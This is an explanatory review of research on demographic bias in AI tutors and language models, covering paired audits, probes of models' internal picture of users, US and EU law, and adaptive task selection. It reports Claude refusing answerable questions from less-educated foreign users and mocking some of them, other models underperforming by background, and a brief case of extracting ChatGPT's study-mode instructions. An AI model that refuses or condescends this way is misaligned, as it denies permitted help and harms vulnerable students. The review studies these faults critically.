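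The number of individual results that chance is unlikely to explain follows a similar pattern. For first language, 21 of 75 results had a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with 12 for family income and 10 for gender. A fair tutor would produce about 4 for each by chance. So the tutors responded to what they were told, but most individual comparisons showed no clear difference.

The direction of the effect also varied between models. In physics, TutorRL recognised mistakes more often for one language group, while DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini recognised them more often for the other. A school that switched tutors could therefore change which group had its mistakes missed more often.

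TutorRL is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to teach better through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this training redistributed bias without removing it. In physics, the effect of background on how the tutor softened corrections fell from 0.29 to 0.16, but its effect on whether the tutor recognised mistakes rose from 0.15 to 0.21. A simple average of bias over all subjects and descriptions fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10, but the effect of first language rose in all three subjects, for example from 0.07 to 0.14 in mathematics.

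This audit and the one by Tan and colleagues also tested names in place of descriptions. Names had smaller and less consistent effects than descriptions on essay feedback, but sometimes had larger effects in the conversations. Llama 3.1 8B had responded little to descriptions, but in physics its average effect reached 0.21 when names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Zhao and colleagues used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so some of that effect may be specific to those names.

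The audit can show that tutors treated students differently, but not which students lost out. The simulated student follows instructions to struggle and doesn't learn from one lesson to the next, so nobody can test it a month later to see which tutor taught it more. Giving a student fewer hints may also help her, if she can manage without them. Deciding who lost out requires real students or a separate argument about good teaching.

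### Wrong answers and condescension

The audits so far mostly assume that a model gives every student correct information. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that this assumption can be wrong. They put a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question and counted correct answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from early 2024 or before.

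Claude answered 95.6% of 1,000 school science questions correctly when it was given no user biography. It scored 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated user from Iran, 91.7% for a less educated American, and 69.3% for a less educated user from Iran. GPT-4 scored between 95% and 97% in the same comparison, so the problem is not inevitable. However, its score fell by two to three percentage points with another set of less educated users.

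Part of the reason is that Claude sometimes declined to answer. Across all experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It sometimes told less educated users that it couldn't answer confidently given their background, but answered the same question correctly for someone else. A tutor that did this would withhold an explanation because it assumed the student couldn't follow one.

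The researchers also read the refusals for condescending, patronising or mocking language. They found it in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users and of the other models' refusals. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". If the 44% held for less educated foreign users, about 1 in 20 of all their questions would have got such a reply. Some replies read as if Claude was acting out the character in the biography, and one announced that it was speaking in broken English. That may explain the mockery, but the explanation wouldn't matter to a student who received such a reply.

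These were exam questions from adults with invented or adapted biographies, not tutoring sessions. The closest equivalent in a tutor is a memory feature that adds facts about the student to every conversation. If a girl once mentioned that her parents had left school at fourteen, the feature could attach that fact to her question about photosynthesis months later.

### Audits of real tutoring services

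Most of these studies tested general-purpose models with a short prompt. A company's tutor may have long instructions, a fixed curriculum and a separate system for choosing questions, any of which could reduce or increase bias. Few public audits cover such products. Zhao and colleagues cite *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) as evidence of demographic bias in deployed commercial tutors. Running one tutor on several models, as the title describes, is useful because a company can replace its product's model without changing anything a school sees.

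UPchieve is an American non-profit whose volunteers tutor low-income students online. For its paper *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, it had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus estimate students' scores on a standardised test from transcripts of 66 real sessions with human tutors. It compared the estimates with the actual scores and found no statistically significant difference in error by race.

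That result is weak evidence of fairness. The main test for GPT-4 Turbo had about nine sessions per racial group, so it could easily have missed a large bias. Each transcript also came from a different student, with a different topic and tutor, so the test wasn't a paired audit. UPchieve had planned to create matched transcripts by having models rewrite sessions in African American English or a mixture of Spanish and English. The models produced outdated stereotypes or plain Spanish, so the researchers dropped the plan.

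They did notice two problems that would affect a tutor's expectations. The models tended to rate students too generously, even when instructed to be critical, and to accept students' claims that they were bad at mathematics, whether or not the transcript supported them. If the girl who dropped a minus sign typed "sorry, I'm terrible at this", a tutor with the same tendency could lower its estimate of her even with no information about her family.

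## Whether a tutor can avoid inferring background

A developer who wants a tutor to judge only the student's work might add "Do not infer the student's background" to its instructions. Many language models can then avoid stating a guess, but there is much less evidence that the instruction stops background from affecting what the tutor does.

When the student from Brazil writes "importante", any reader who knows Portuguese can infer something about her first language from the spelling. The model may also represent that she speaks Portuguese, meaning that something in its internal activity corresponds to that fact, and it may act on the fact, for example by setting easier work. A model could represent her first language without using it, or react to the spelling without representing anything about her.

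### What the text gives away

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 and asked it to guess each writer's gender and whether English was the writer's first language. It could also answer "uncertain". When it did guess, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time, depending on the essay topic, and about first language 75% to 87% of the time. Always guessing "native speaker" would have been right for 75% to 97% of the essays on each topic, so the language figures are less impressive than they look.

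GPT-4o also scored the essays in separate sessions. On some topics, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. The stated guess can't have caused this, since the scoring sessions didn't include it. The model may have made the same guess while scoring without stating it, or essays with many signs of a second language may be harder for it to score. A rule against stating guesses wouldn't help the writer in either case.

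Ordinary conversations seem to reveal less about users' backgrounds. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to infer seven user traits from 7,481 real chats. It beat a baseline of always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33 out of 100, while that baseline would have scored about 60. A tutor that guessed students' backgrounds from a chat would often be wrong.

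Some models will guess a writer's background if asked, even without any clues. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no clues about the writer, such as "How can I apply for university scholarships?", and asked them to infer who had written each one. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a group almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly described a white, educated, well-off person living in a city. When the researchers told the models to abstain, guesses about race and gender almost disappeared, though some about education remained. This is good evidence that an instruction can stop a model from stating a guess, but the test didn't measure whether the instruction also changed the models' ordinary answers.

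### Looking inside the model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for unstated guesses in the internal activity of Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played someone of a given age, gender, level of education or social class. After each conversation they added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the model's activity at that point, as a list of 5,120 numbers. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each number *x* by a weight *w* and convert the total into a probability:

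$$P(\text{trait}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{5120}x_{5120})}}$$

The probes identified the user's group 94% to 98% of the time on conversations held out for testing. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had a "user model", an internal representation of the person it was talking to.

But a probe can succeed just because the answer is obvious from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the same conversations using only the words and short sequences of letters, without a language model. The table compares these classifiers with the probes.

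| Trait | Probe on the model's activity | Classifier on the wording alone | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Social class | 97% | 96% | 33% |

Every difference between the probe and the wording classifier is within the margin of error. That isn't surprising, since language models had written the conversations to display the trait. Some of the clues were habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The probes' high accuracy therefore neither establishes nor rules out that the model has an internal picture of the user.

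Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment to which this criticism doesn't apply. They pushed the model's activity in the direction that a probe associated with a group, and compared the answers. Without this intervention, the model answered a question about travelling to Hawaii by offering both direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low social class, it said that no direct flights were available. So something in the model related to class can make its answers worse. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

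### A dashboard for the user

Chen and colleagues built the probes into a dashboard next to the chat window. It showed the current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, with a confidence percentage for each, and let the user change an estimate and get a new answer. They tested it with 19 people, nearly all of them highly educated.

After six turns of conversation, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). Participants found effects the researchers hadn't expected. One man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, and the model cut the trip to eight days when he set his social class to low. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said she was sad that the better settings didn't match her own profile.

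Most participants wanted to see the readings, though several found them uncomfortable, and one pointed out that a poorer user might not like having to select "low". A thirteen-year-old who saw a rating of her social class beside her algebra could reasonably feel insulted. A dashboard like this would probably be more useful to a developer or teacher checking a tutor than to the student.

### Miso soup and hedged requests

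Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users say about themselves from what others might assume about them. They trained probes only on introductions, such as "Hello, I am a 16-year-old", including some that revealed nothing. They then tested the probes on conversations in which users never stated their background but mentioned foods (miso soup, in one case), drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group.

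With stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The training introductions didn't mention food or hobbies, so the probes couldn't have learned to match those words to groups. This makes the result better evidence than the earlier probes gave that the models represent the user's background. It isn't conclusive, because activity associated with "Asian" might represent the topic rather than the user.

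The models' answers changed too, at least for some groups. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user's own culture that featured Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when the researchers asked, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. So asking a tutor what it has assumed about a student is a poor way to find out.

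Users who stated their gender didn't always correct the model's assumption about it. When their hobbies were associated with another gender, the Llama probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. The researchers could fix this by pushing the model's activity towards the stated group. For users who had stated nothing, they tried pushing it towards "no information", which is close to what a developer means by "do not infer". That generally failed, and the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

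A model can also hold information that has no visible effect. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. The first version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "I think" and "we", and the second removed them. For emails and job applications, the four models tested generally answered the first version in plainer language. Adding a man's or woman's name made no difference to the answers, although the researchers could detect the name's gender inside the model they examined. A developer who tested only names would therefore have missed the effect of wording.

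That study included no students, but students also hedge. If one student writes "subtract 3" and another writes "I think maybe you subtract 3?", a tutor with the same tendency might give the second student a simpler explanation of the next step. The simpler explanation could be a mistake, or the student could really be unsure.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Models respond very differently when a user states her group than when her dialect suggests it, which suggests that they don't simply infer a student's group and treat her accordingly. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often, and their answers were less similar to the original text. When the request was in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were closer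 to the original, though they were also more negative on sensitive subjects. The study used a single invented instruction for each dialect, which for African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have been responding to slang more than to dialect.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. It signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement, and tested three models, including GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, the model appeared to favour Black users under at least one cue and white users under another, by more than chance would explain. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different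 conclusion from the one most cues supported about a third of the time. The audits of tutors described earlier mostly used stated traits, so their results may not hold for students whose background shows only in how they write.

One of the three models, OLMo 2 7B, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two. It might have made a guess that direct questions don't reveal, but the simpler explanation is that it reacted to the wording itself. If so, an instruction not to infer race would not prevent the effect, because the model was not inferring race.

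The topic of a conversation can have a similar effect. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues added requests for advice to the end of real conversations and compared the answers. The largest gaps in recommended salary between groups were small, averaging $342 where statistically significant. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and topic was the best predictor. Models recommended lower salaries after conversations about looking for a job. Younger people have these conversations more often, so they got slightly lower recommendations, which can happen even when a model has no information about age.

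The researchers then told the model not to base its advice on any characteristics of the user. The instruction reduced the differences only for political questions. A tutor would have the same problem if it expected less of a student whose essay was about her shifts at a petrol station than of one whose essay was about a skiing holiday.

### Cues a tutor has to use

Deleting the income field from a student's profile would not remove the cues about her background in her messages, such as a mention that she shares a laptop with two brothers. In algebra, a developer could remove many of these cues by passing only the equations to the tutor, but in an English lesson the cues are often part of the student's work.

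Suppose a student writes, "Yesterday I walk home because I miss the bus." Speakers of African American English, and of several other varieties of English, often don't pronounce the endings of "walked" and "missed". She may know the written forms and have spelled the words as she says them, or she may never have learned that standard written English needs "-ed" here. The spelling is evidence of a dialect and of a possible gap in what she has been taught, so a tutor that ignored it might fail to teach her something she needs.

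The tutor can separate the two without inferring her dialect. It could show her one sentence in formal written English, then ask her to complete two more using the verbs "walk" and "miss". The table uses the earlier example's assumption that a student who knows the skill gets each question right 90% of the time and one who doesn't gets it right 20% of the time. It shows the tutor's estimate of the probability that she knows the written forms if that estimate starts at 50%, and if it starts at 30% because the tutor has detected her dialect.

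| | Starts at 50% | Starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| After two right answers | 95% | 90% |
| After two wrong answers | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The starting estimate hardly matters once the tutor has asked the student two short questions. If she gets them right, the tutor can remind her to use the written forms in her essay. If she gets them wrong, it can teach her the -ed ending. It should ask the same questions of anyone who writes "I miss the bus" about yesterday, and expect "missed" in everyone's final draft. Her answers aren't evidence of whether she can support an argument or solve an equation, so they shouldn't affect what the tutor expects of her in those tasks.

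The same approach works for the student who wrote "I think maybe you subtract 3?" The tutor can give her another equation and see whether she solves it.

### What a developer can still require

A developer can't promise that a language model will never represent a student's background, and currently has no reliable way to check whether it does. Three narrower requirements are realistic.

The tutor should not explicitly guess a student's background, either in its messages or in any notes it writes while choosing a task. Results from Panda and colleagues suggest that an instruction can largely prevent such guesses about race and gender, though less reliably about education.

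The tutor also should not store guesses about a student's background. After the lesson on past tenses, its memory might record that the student left off "-ed" twice and then got two questions right, but it should not record that she probably speaks a dialect or comes from a poor area. That note would carry over to the next lesson, which might be on fractions. If she asks for definitions in Portuguese, the tutor can store the request, since she made it herself.

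Finally, background should have no effect on task level or standard when students' answers are equal. A developer can test this with a paired audit that varies the name, dialect or topic, without having to determine what the model represents. Given what Tonneau and colleagues found, the test needs several kinds of cue. It also needs a definition of equal answers for each lesson. If two paragraphs use the same evidence but one says "I miss the bus" and the other "I missed the bus", they are equal in a lesson on using evidence but not in a lesson on past tenses.

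## What the law and developers' own rules say

A developer who requires that a student's background have no effect on task difficulty goes further than the law requires. Legislators in the United States and the European Union wrote their rules mostly for admissions, placement and discipline, so lawyers have to work out how those rules apply to a tutor that chooses a student's next problem.

### Different treatment and unequal effects

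Anti-discrimination law covers two kinds of complaint. The first is about treating people differently because of a protected trait (one the law lists, such as race or disability). A tutor does this if it sets easier equations for Hispanic students because they are Hispanic. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and European lawyers call it direct discrimination.

Suppose instead that the tutor sets easier equations for everyone who logs in after ten at night, and that this affects 30% of Hispanic students and 10% of white students. The rule doesn't mention ethnicity, but it burdens Hispanic students more, which is called disparate impact or indirect discrimination. Even where the law covers it, a school can usually defend the rule by showing that it meets a real educational need and that a less harmful rule wouldn't meet that need.

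In the narrow sense, proxy discrimination means deliberately using a neutral feature to stand in for a protected trait, which courts treat as a form of disparate treatment. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a broader definition in 2020, under which proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral feature harms a protected group and is useful for prediction at least partly because it correlates with the protected trait, whether or not anyone intends this. Under the broader definition, a tutor that uses late logins to predict low scores is discriminating by proxy if the prediction works only because late logins track ethnicity, but not if it works because tired students make more mistakes.

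Most lists of protected traits omit family income. American civil rights statutes don't cover it in education, and in 1973 the Supreme Court refused to give poorer families the constitutional protection that racial groups have. The girl who got easier equations because of her family's income would probably have no federal discrimination claim on that ground alone.

### Race, language and disability in American schools

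Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in programmes that receive federal money. The law covers nearly all public schools, but usually not a company that sells a tutor directly to families. A school that let a tutor use race to choose a student's work would almost certainly break this law, even if the tutor relied on accurate averages for each racial group.

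The law on unequal effects, or disparate impact, has changed a great deal. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue under Title VI over effects alone, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to abandon such cases. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules that December, and the Department of Education, which matters more to schools, did the same in July 2026. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026) reported in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* that the department's regulations on the subject went back more than 60 years.

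The U.S. Department of Education argues that the old rules let statistics alone prove a violation, and so pushed schools into considering race. Sixty organisations reply in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026) that the change will enable policies that disproportionately harm students because of race or national origin. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, expected a legal challenge. They also note that state civil rights laws remain in force, and some cover unequal effects.

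Unequal effects can still be evidence of a hidden purpose. In July 2025 the Attorney General warned schools and other recipients of federal money against "unlawful proxies", neutral criteria chosen to stand in for race. One of her examples was recruiting in particular areas because of their racial make-up. In its note *U.S. DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, the law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between that guidance, which recommended checking the racial impact of neutral criteria, and the later rule, which removed liability for the impact itself.

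Schools also have legal duties to treat some students differently by giving them support. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that giving Chinese-speaking students in San Francisco the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else did not amount to equal treatment. That decision relied partly on rules about discriminatory effects, so it is weaker today. But a separate law that Congress passed the same year requires schools to take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers, and the 2026 change doesn't affect it. A school would have good legal grounds for giving the student from Brazil a Portuguese glossary, but easier algebra wouldn't remove a language barrier. However, courts have let schools concentrate on English for a while, as long as they then help students catch up in other subjects.

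Disability law is the closest American law comes to a rule about expectations. The main special education statute, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, states that "low expectations" have held back its implementation. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in the case of Endrew F., an autistic boy in Colorado whose goals had barely changed from year to year. It held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to let a child make progress appropriate to his circumstances, and that every child should have the chance to meet challenging objectives. Other federal laws require accommodations such as extra time. If a tutor set easier reading because a student's profile listed dyslexia, and nobody had changed the student's goals, the school could face legal problems under these laws.

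### The next exercise and the next course

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process";
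- assessing the level of education a person should receive or will be able to access;
- watching for cheating in tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the second item only to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not to formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way. This is narrower than the item's literal wording, which covers almost every adaptive tutor, since a tutor marks an answer and uses the result to choose the next question. Under the guidelines, adaptive systems that adjust difficulty "based on a student's performance" are outside the high-risk category. A tutor becomes high-risk if a teacher uses its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades.

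The third item is harder to separate from tutoring. Under the draft, it includes tools that place students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes, and systems that use a student's current knowledge to determine the most suitable course, programme or "training module" to take next. Giving the girl one easier equation is therefore outside the category, while putting her in a lower mathematics class for the year is inside it. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a tutor that makes her finish a unit on negative numbers before she can continue, because a module could last a term or an afternoon.

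The exclusion for adaptive tutors describes systems that respond to performance, and the draft doesn't discuss a tutor that sets exercises by background. It treats a system that assigns pupils to schools by home address as profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone's life. Profiling prevents a system on the high-risk list from using the Act's exemptions, but it doesn't put a system on that list. A tutor that chose exercises by family income could therefore avoid the high-risk duties, provided it had no part in grades or placement.

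For disability, the draft draws the line roughly where supporters of the third position would. It covers software that sorts students with special needs into different programmes, but not a learning companion that gives a dyslexic student text-to-speech and extra time.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines have no timetable for adoption and won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment passed that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

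Older European discrimination law already applies. A 2000 EU directive bans direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in education. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled on a related case in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). Czech schools had used psychological tests to send children to special schools with a simpler curriculum, and in Ostrava a Roma child was 27 times as likely as a non-Roma child to be sent to one. The court found indirect discrimination even though the tests applied to everyone, and it did not require proof that anyone meant to harm Roma children. The ruling suggests that judging only a student's work may not be enough to make a placement lawful, although those children spent years on the simpler curriculum and a tutor can change course in minutes.

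### Sensitive data and guesses

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other traits. An organisation needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to use such data. A diagnosis of dyslexia would normally count as health data. Family income, gender and first language are ordinary personal data, though a first language can sometimes reveal ethnic origin.

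Guesses about a student can also count as specially protected data. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. It held that a partner's name deserved special protection because readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from it. The court has since said that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. If a tutor's notes record that a student is "probably Roma", the school and the company therefore have a legal problem even if the guess is wrong.

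It is less clear whether data counts as sensitive when nobody draws the inference. An essay about Ramadan could reveal its writer's religion, but if that alone made it sensitive data, schools could hardly handle any essays. The status of the data is also unclear when a language model responds to such a cue without stating a guess.

The GDPR also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. A company that wanted to use family income to choose questions would have to explain why a few answers from the student wouldn't be enough. That would be difficult, because a student's answers soon become more informative than their background. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Placing a student in a lower course for a year might count as such a decision, though giving them one easier equation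 surely would not.

The law treats bias checks more favourably. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, allows developers to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and extends this permission to systems that aren't high-risk. With safeguards, a company can therefore hold data on students' ethnicity to check whether its tutor underestimates one group. Baker and colleagues recommended a similar division for dropout models.

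### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. Under its "Uphold fairness" rule, the model should consider relevant context, treat similar cases similarly, and not discriminate on demographic details or protected traits. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this among the rules in the February 2025 version that a company building a product on the model can't switch off.

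The fairness rule seems to require that the girl and the boy who gave identical answers get the same next equation. A supporter of the first position could reply that family income is relevant context, so the cases aren't similar. The rule doesn't settle whether they are, because it doesn't cover how hard to make a student's work.

OpenAI's Model Spec also covers feedback. The company wants its models to understand a user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate, which would rule out only praising the phone-ban paragraph. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, including that models should neither condescend to teenagers nor treat them as adults.

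Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) counts condescension about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions as a failing. It tells Claude to adjust when there are signs that it is talking to a child, but not to make unfounded assumptions about age from inconclusive evidence. It also tells Claude to refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users, even when a business instructs it to. This protection covers only discrimination that the law prohibits, so in most of the United States it wouldn't cover family income. The constitution's general warnings against condescension would still apply, but it has no specific rule about setting easier work for a group.

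In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions behind its study mode. The instructions were to ask about a student's goals and grade level if the model didn't know them, and to aim explanations at a tenth-grader if the student didn't answer. That default was the same for everyone, and rather high for a thirteen-year-old. OpenAI can change these instructions at any time. Google's published principles for LearnLM, its family of models tuned for teaching, include adapting to the learner, which a developer holding any of the three positions could accept.

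These rules all describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* acknowledges that the model's outputs might not always match the document, and audits have found that OpenAI's models treated students differently by background despite the fairness rule.

### Easier work for one postcode

If a tutor sets easier work for every student in a particular postcode, how the law treats this depends largely on why the system includes postcodes. The table assumes a publicly funded school.

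| Reason for using the postcode | US federal law, late 2026 | EU discrimination law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone chose it because of the residents' ethnicity | Unlawful | Unlawful, as direct discrimination |
| A model learned it from old scores, and it burdens one ethnic group more | Agencies no longer act on the effect alone | Unlawful unless the school can justify it |
| It burdens poorer students, but no ethnic group more than others | Probably no civil rights claim | Outside the directive on race |

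The first row is the only one where the law is settled, although intent is hard to prove. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that knowing about a harmful effect isn't enough to show intent, and that the decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of that effect. If a school learns in October that its tutor gives easier work to students in a mostly Black neighbourhood and does nothing until June, a court might treat the delay as evidence of intent, but the delay alone probably wouldn't prove it.

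American courts have accepted some uses of postcodes. Boston once filled most places at its selective public schools by ranking students within their own ZIP codes. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, with two justices dissenting. But Boston was trying to spread places across the city. A tutor that sets lower expectations for students from one neighbourhood does nearly the opposite.

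In the closest European case, a Bulgarian power company had mounted electricity meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, saying that residents tampered with them. Customers elsewhere had theirs at eye level. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that this could be direct discrimination if ethnicity was behind the policy. Otherwise it would be indirect discrimination, unless the company could show that nothing less harmful would prevent tampering. The court also let a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma bring the complaint, because she had suffered the same treatment as her neighbours.

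A school defending the postcode rule would face the same test of necessity, which would be hard to pass because the school could use a five-question diagnostic instead. The diagnostic would identify the students who need easier work, including those at other postcodes, without holding back a strong student because of her address. This is a prediction, since no court appears to have decided a case like this about a tutor.

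A rule that gives easier work to students from one postcode would probably avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties if it affected only the next exercise, but not if it decided which course a student took. Under the GDPR, a postcode is ordinary personal data until someone uses it to infer ethnicity. The developers' own rules might not help much either. A language model told to apply the postcode rule may not recognise the postcode as a proxy for background. If separate software picks the exercise before the model receives the student's message, neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution governs the choice.

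## Training and testing a tutor for the right level of challenge

The law leaves most decisions about task level to the tutor's developer, who can turn the aim into two requirements. Students who give the same answers must get the same task level and standard, whatever their backgrounds. The tutor must also adjust both to match each student's answers when students with the same background answer differently.

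Write $L(h,b)$ for the level the tutor chooses after a history of answers $h$ from a student with background $b$. The two requirements are then

$$L(h,b) = L(h,b') \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(h,b) \neq L(h',b)$$

The first requirement applies to any two backgrounds, and the second applies whenever the two histories show clearly different ability. A tutor that gives everyone the same worksheet meets the first requirement and fails the second, as does one that picks problems at random. Both would get a perfect score on an audit that looked only for differences between groups.

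The second requirement, applied to the standard, means that the tutor should ask for more as the student's work improves. Once the student from Brazil supports every claim with evidence, the tutor should ask her to answer an objection. The two requirements don't restrict the help she can choose, and they don't apply to a goal that a student's parents and teachers have formally changed.

### Leaving the choice of task to an estimate

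The most direct way to meet the first requirement is to keep background information out of the part of the tutor that picks the task. One program marks the answers, updates an explicit estimate of the student's ability, and uses it to choose the next problem. A language model then explains that problem. The language model may be given the student's preference for definitions in Portuguese, but it cannot choose an easier problem. Putting the ability estimate in the language model's prompt instead is less reliable because, as Borchers and Shou found, a model may not adapt to what the prompt contains.

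In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive AI tutor in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same videos, chatbot and bank of 40 problems per module. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of the next problem.

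The algorithm used a language model to count each student's meaningful attempts, ignoring submissions that only fixed a typo or the formatting. It couldn't use ordinary knowledge tracing because students rarely got their code right the first time and resubmitted it until it worked, so whether a submission was right or wrong revealed little about what they knew. The count of meaningful attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of attempts.

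The algorithm assumes that the number of attempts a student needs falls with practice:

$$E_{\text{next}} = c + (E - c)\,e^{-\tau(1.2 + a)}$$

Here *E* is the number of attempts she would need on a reference problem, *c* is the number she will eventually settle at, τ is her learning speed, and *a* is the difficulty of the problem she has just solved, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The target difficulty rises one level when the gap between *E* and *c* has shrunk to 60% of its original size, and again at 40% and 20%. If a student's learning speed were known to be 0.3, the algorithm would set two easy problems, one medium and one hard before the first very hard one. At a speed of 0.1, it would set five easy, two medium and two hard problems first, so the first very hard problem would be the tenth instead of the fifth.

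In practice, the algorithm has to estimate a student's speed. It keeps a list of possible students with different speeds and starting points, and after each problem it gives more weight to those who would have needed about as many attempts as the real student did.

On a written exam taken without AI or any other device, students who had the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The two groups had solved almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group had spent longer on them. That extra time seems to account for most of the gain, although the researchers can't be sure because they didn't assign study time at random.

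The result is less secure than it looks because its statistical significance depends on leaving out 154 final-year students. Chung and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, which covers 770 students, because delays meant that the algorithm ran for only about half of their course. That reason is sensible, but this exclusion was not among those they had registered in advance, and the effect is smaller when the students are included.

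Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. Students at less selective schools gained 0.17, compared with 0.04 at more selective ones. Adaptive practice may therefore help most when students start behind, but both differences could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between experience levels about one time in seven, and a gap as large as the one between schools more than one time in three.

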